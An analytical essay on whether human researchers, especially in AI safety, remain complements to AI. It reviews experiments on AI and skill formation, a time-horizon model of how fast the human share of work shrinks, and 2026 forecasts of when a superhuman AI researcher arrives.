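Employment figures can't settle this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data showing that the number of US software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while the number of older developers at the same firms grew by 6 to 12%. But Rost and Stephany cite research in which the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakens after accounting for remote work. They also cite a study of job postings in 110 economies that found no significantly larger decline for juniors than for seniors. Fourie found that economics papers that disclosed AI use credited more assistants. Even a clear fall in junior jobs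 would not show how fast the remaining juniors learn.

Experiments are more informative. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. With the agent, novices produced code as accurate as more skilled students' code, as the opposing view predicts. But agent users understood their own code much less well than chatbot users did, and the less skilled agent users understood it least.

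The students then had to extend their code without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better than those who hadn't, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the better code they started with. The result also matters for hiring, because employers can't easily tell who understands their code when everyone submits good code.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested learning more directly by randomly assigning 52 mostly junior engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Anthropic, which published the trial, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%, with no significant difference in speed. The gap was largest on debugging, a skill people need to check AI's work. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*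 notes that the group without AI ran into three times as many errors and may have learned by solving them.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used AI. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers who asked AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. A few who had AI write the code but then questioned it about the result scored highest, at 86%. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able engineers may have asked more questions.

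The best evidence for the opposing view comes from Anthropic's coding sessions. Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task achieved verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate to expert. If that pattern held in research, a junior researcher with a working grasp of the subject could direct AI nearly as well as an expert. However, the ratings are somewhat circular, because Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Coding sessions also rarely require users to judge a threat model, and a working grasp may not be enough for that.

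So far, AI seems to help novices produce their first useful work sooner without helping them learn faster, and it may slow their learning. But the experiments lasted hours, and becoming a senior researcher takes years. A safety fellowship could run a longer test by asking a random half of its fellows to complete one project without AI-written code. A year later, it could compare how well the two groups find flaws planted in a study.

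## How long could people remain complements to AI in research?

Training as a researcher takes years and is worthwhile only if people can still add something to AI's work when the training ends. How long people will be able to do so depends mainly on how fast the human share of the work shrinks, because an extra researcher's value first rises and then falls as AI takes over more tasks.

### From time horizons to a shrinking human share

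No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI has taken over, so Tadepalli estimates the rate of automation from time horizons. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The method assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that is spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

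Tadepalli also assumes that above four hours, task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for large incomes. This gives

human share = constant × (time horizon)^(−k)

where a higher k means that fewer working hours go to very long tasks. At the baseline value of 1.31, doubling the horizon multiplies the human share by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40. Each doubling therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

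Suppose people now do half of the work, roughly as in the sabotage study. For their share to reach 1%, it has to fall by a factor of 50:

number of doublings = ln 50 ÷ (1.31 × ln 2) ≈ 4.3

In the data Tadepalli uses, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so this takes about 19 months. Starting from two-thirds instead of half adds only six weeks. The value of k matters much more. The same change takes 13 months at the top of Tadepalli's range for k (1.87) and 47 months at the bottom (0.52).

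The next table shows the value of an extra researcher at these rates, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and that humans do 50% of the work at the start. The ranges in parentheses come from the range for k.

| AI labor relative to the human workforce | Months until an extra researcher's value peaks | Months until the gain is gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2 (2–6) | 8 (6–20) |
| 100 times | 8 (5–19) | 19 (13–47) |
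| 1,000 times | 13 (9–33) | 29 (21–74) |

Each row keeps the amount of AI labor fixed. In practice it grows, which keeps researchers scarce for longer. AI labor would have to grow about 12.5-fold a year to cancel out the shrinking human share completely. In Tadepalli's baseline, better algorithms let the same computing power do about 2.5 times as much work each year, so the remaining factor of five would have to come from more chips. With better algorithms alone, the lab in the top row would lose its gain after about 12 months instead of 8.

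### What the conversion assumes

These durations hold only if a task's length reflects how hard it is for AI, and if safety research resembles METR's tasks. Both assumptions are doubtful. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context. A safety researcher may take only an afternoon to define sabotage and still get the definition wrong in a way that no test detects.

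The data on long tasks are also thin. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. On the fitted curve, tasks longer than that make up about 10% of the work, so the fall from 10% to 1%, which takes about 11 of the 19 months, is extrapolated entirely beyond the data.

The method also gives an implausibly low figure for the current human share. In METR's collection, 74% of working hours go to tasks longer than four hours. With a time horizon of 16 hours, the formula would leave people about 12% of the work. Yet OpenAI's agents finish less than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they get. A human share of 50% would correspond to a horizon of only about 5.4 hours. The 19-month figure can still be right if horizons in real research are shorter but grow at the same rate,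 though nobody has shown that they do.

Some work may not follow the trend. Suppose people do 50 of the sabotage study's 100 days of work, including 15 days choosing the question and defining sabotage. If longer horizons don't reduce those 15 days, while the other 35 shrink at the baseline rate, people still do about 16% of the work after 19 months. With AI labor equal to 100 times the human workforce, an extra researcher would then be worth 24 times as much as without AI. If all 50 days had shrunk at the baseline rate, an extra researcher would be worth no more than without AI.

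The trend could also change. If horizons doubled every 196 days, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, the fall from 50% to 1% would take 28 months. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. If that computing power stopped growing and software kept improving at the same pace, the fall would take about 40 months.

### Tadepalli's simulation

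In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more computing power or researchers only if two kinds of returns exceed one:

- efficiency returns, the number of times AI's output per unit of computing power doubles when research effort doubles
- capability returns, the number of times the ceiling that human tasks place on research output doubles when research effort doubles

The baseline estimates of returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Tadepalli drew the six inputs behind these estimates at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of draws. Only efficiency fell short of one in 37%, only capability did in 7%, and both did in the other 7%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws.

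The 49% is the share of draws that produced such an acceleration, not the probability that one will happen. Tadepalli chose the ranges for the draws to span the published estimates, and different ranges would give a different share. The estimates of efficiency progress alone run from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could prevent an acceleration, and AI with better research judgment than the best people, which could cause one.

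For researchers, the finding about efficiency may matter more than the 49%. At the baseline, with computing power fixed, the human share shrinks by a factor of 3.2 while AI labor grows by a factor of 2.5. The automated share would then eventually pass the threshold beyond which people lose their scarcity value, even without self-sustaining acceleration.

### Forecasts of full automation

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects the change soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest single reason was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large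 AI-driven speedup by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research speedup per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
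| Extending Anthropic's figures on how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The group's forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group has also looked for alternatives to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider it a huge weakness that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

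People could still complement AI after the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues define this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. A company with that preference could still do better with both. In the four-task O-ring example, machines of quality 0.5 produce 16 times as much alone as a person does alone, but 32 times as much if the person does one of the tasks.

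Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the group has overreacted to METR's estimate. Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. If that computing power were twice its trend level, AI capabilities would improve 1.24 times as fast even without extra help from AI labor. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a big part of the explanation, but it did not rule out extra computing power for experiments.

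Tadepalli also doubts the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported, which reached 12-fold in informal polls. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3. This estimate is a useful check on the larger figures, but it understates how much AI helps compared with having none, because GPT-5.2 was already a capable model.

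Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that better AI software would set off runaway progress within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's main reason is that he sees too little evidence that AI could keep improving by many orders of magnitude with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. His 2040 date seems to cover all work, not only AI research, so their forecasts for researchers may be closer than the dates suggest.

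Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the conversation, had recently moved toward Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. One important reason is AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. That progress is a weaker reason to expect the same in safety research, where people often can't check the answer.

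The growth economist Charles Jones (2026), who is not the Jones who modeled lab budgets, gives a more general reason for delay in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks like this, which he calls "weak links". Jones adds that weak links may also make the risks arrive sooner, because an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack a financial system. Demand for safety research could therefore rise well before AI can do most of it.

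The weak-links argument is convincing about how much automation large gains require, but it includes no estimate of how long that automation will take. At Tadepalli's baseline rate, the human share falls from 50% to 10% in less than eight months. People remain bottlenecks for years only if some links are automated much more slowly than that rate implies.

Some researchers think people will remain complements to AI in research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years, which would make good ideas more valuable than good execution. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, even if AI does everything that can be specified. Narayanan points out that the highest of Anthropic's automation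 levels is still at 0%. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and arrived at a date of late 2027. Since the highest level hasn't started to rise, any such date depends on how quickly automation at the lower levels turns into full autonomy.

### Why the evidence may not settle it

Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed in similar ways. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four models that participants had in mind.

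| Model | What happens to AI research | What happens to human researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explosion | Automation speeds up research, which soon removes the remaining bottlenecks | Their role drops toward zero |
| Fizzle | Automation spreads, but progress gets too hard to keep accelerating | Their role shrinks even though AI's abilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | AI can't automate some activities, and these limit the overall speed | They stay closely involved |
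| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | They stay central, but their tasks change |

Each side can explain away evidence for the other. If AI takes over more tasks, people who expect fast progress conclude that the remaining tasks will soon follow, while those who expect slow progress reply that AI took over these tasks first because they were unusually easy to specify and score. The acceleration since the workshop counts against an early fizzle but is compatible with the other three models.

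### Signs that the complementary phase is ending

The most direct test would compare AI-only teams with teams that combine people and AI. A lab could randomly assign similar projects to both kinds of team and give each team the same budget, so that the AI-only teams spend on extra AI labor what the mixed teams spend on researchers' salaries. As long as the mixed teams do better, a researcher is worth more than the AI labor the same money buys. The people judging the results shouldn't know which teams were mixed, and for safety studies they would also have to look for flawed threat models.

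Companies could also ask managers how much AI labor they would give up to keep one more researcher. OpenAI asked researchers nearly the reverse in its survey, namely how many colleagues they would give up for better AI. That number could rise even as each remaining researcher becomes more valuable. The complementary phase ends when managers would pay no more for an extra researcher than for AI that does the same work.

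Price cuts on existing models provide another test of whether people still complement AI, because a price cut doesn't add to the tasks AI can do. If people are still complements, a lab on a fixed budget should respond by hiring more of them. If it hires fewer, AI has probably become a substitute.

Toner and colleagues suggest several signs that companies could track:

- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed
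- how often people review AI's work or step in
- whether companies lay off junior engineers while they hire research scientists
- whether further progress keeps creating tasks that only people can do

Layoffs may come late, because a company can sideline its researchers before it changes whom it hires. The other signs should appear earlier, probably at different times for different tasks. In Anthropic's experiments on known alignment failures, for example, researchers' starting ideas had already stopped helping. AI companies hold most of the relevant data and publish them voluntarily and unevenly, so outsiders may not learn that people have stopped being complements to AI until some time afterwards.
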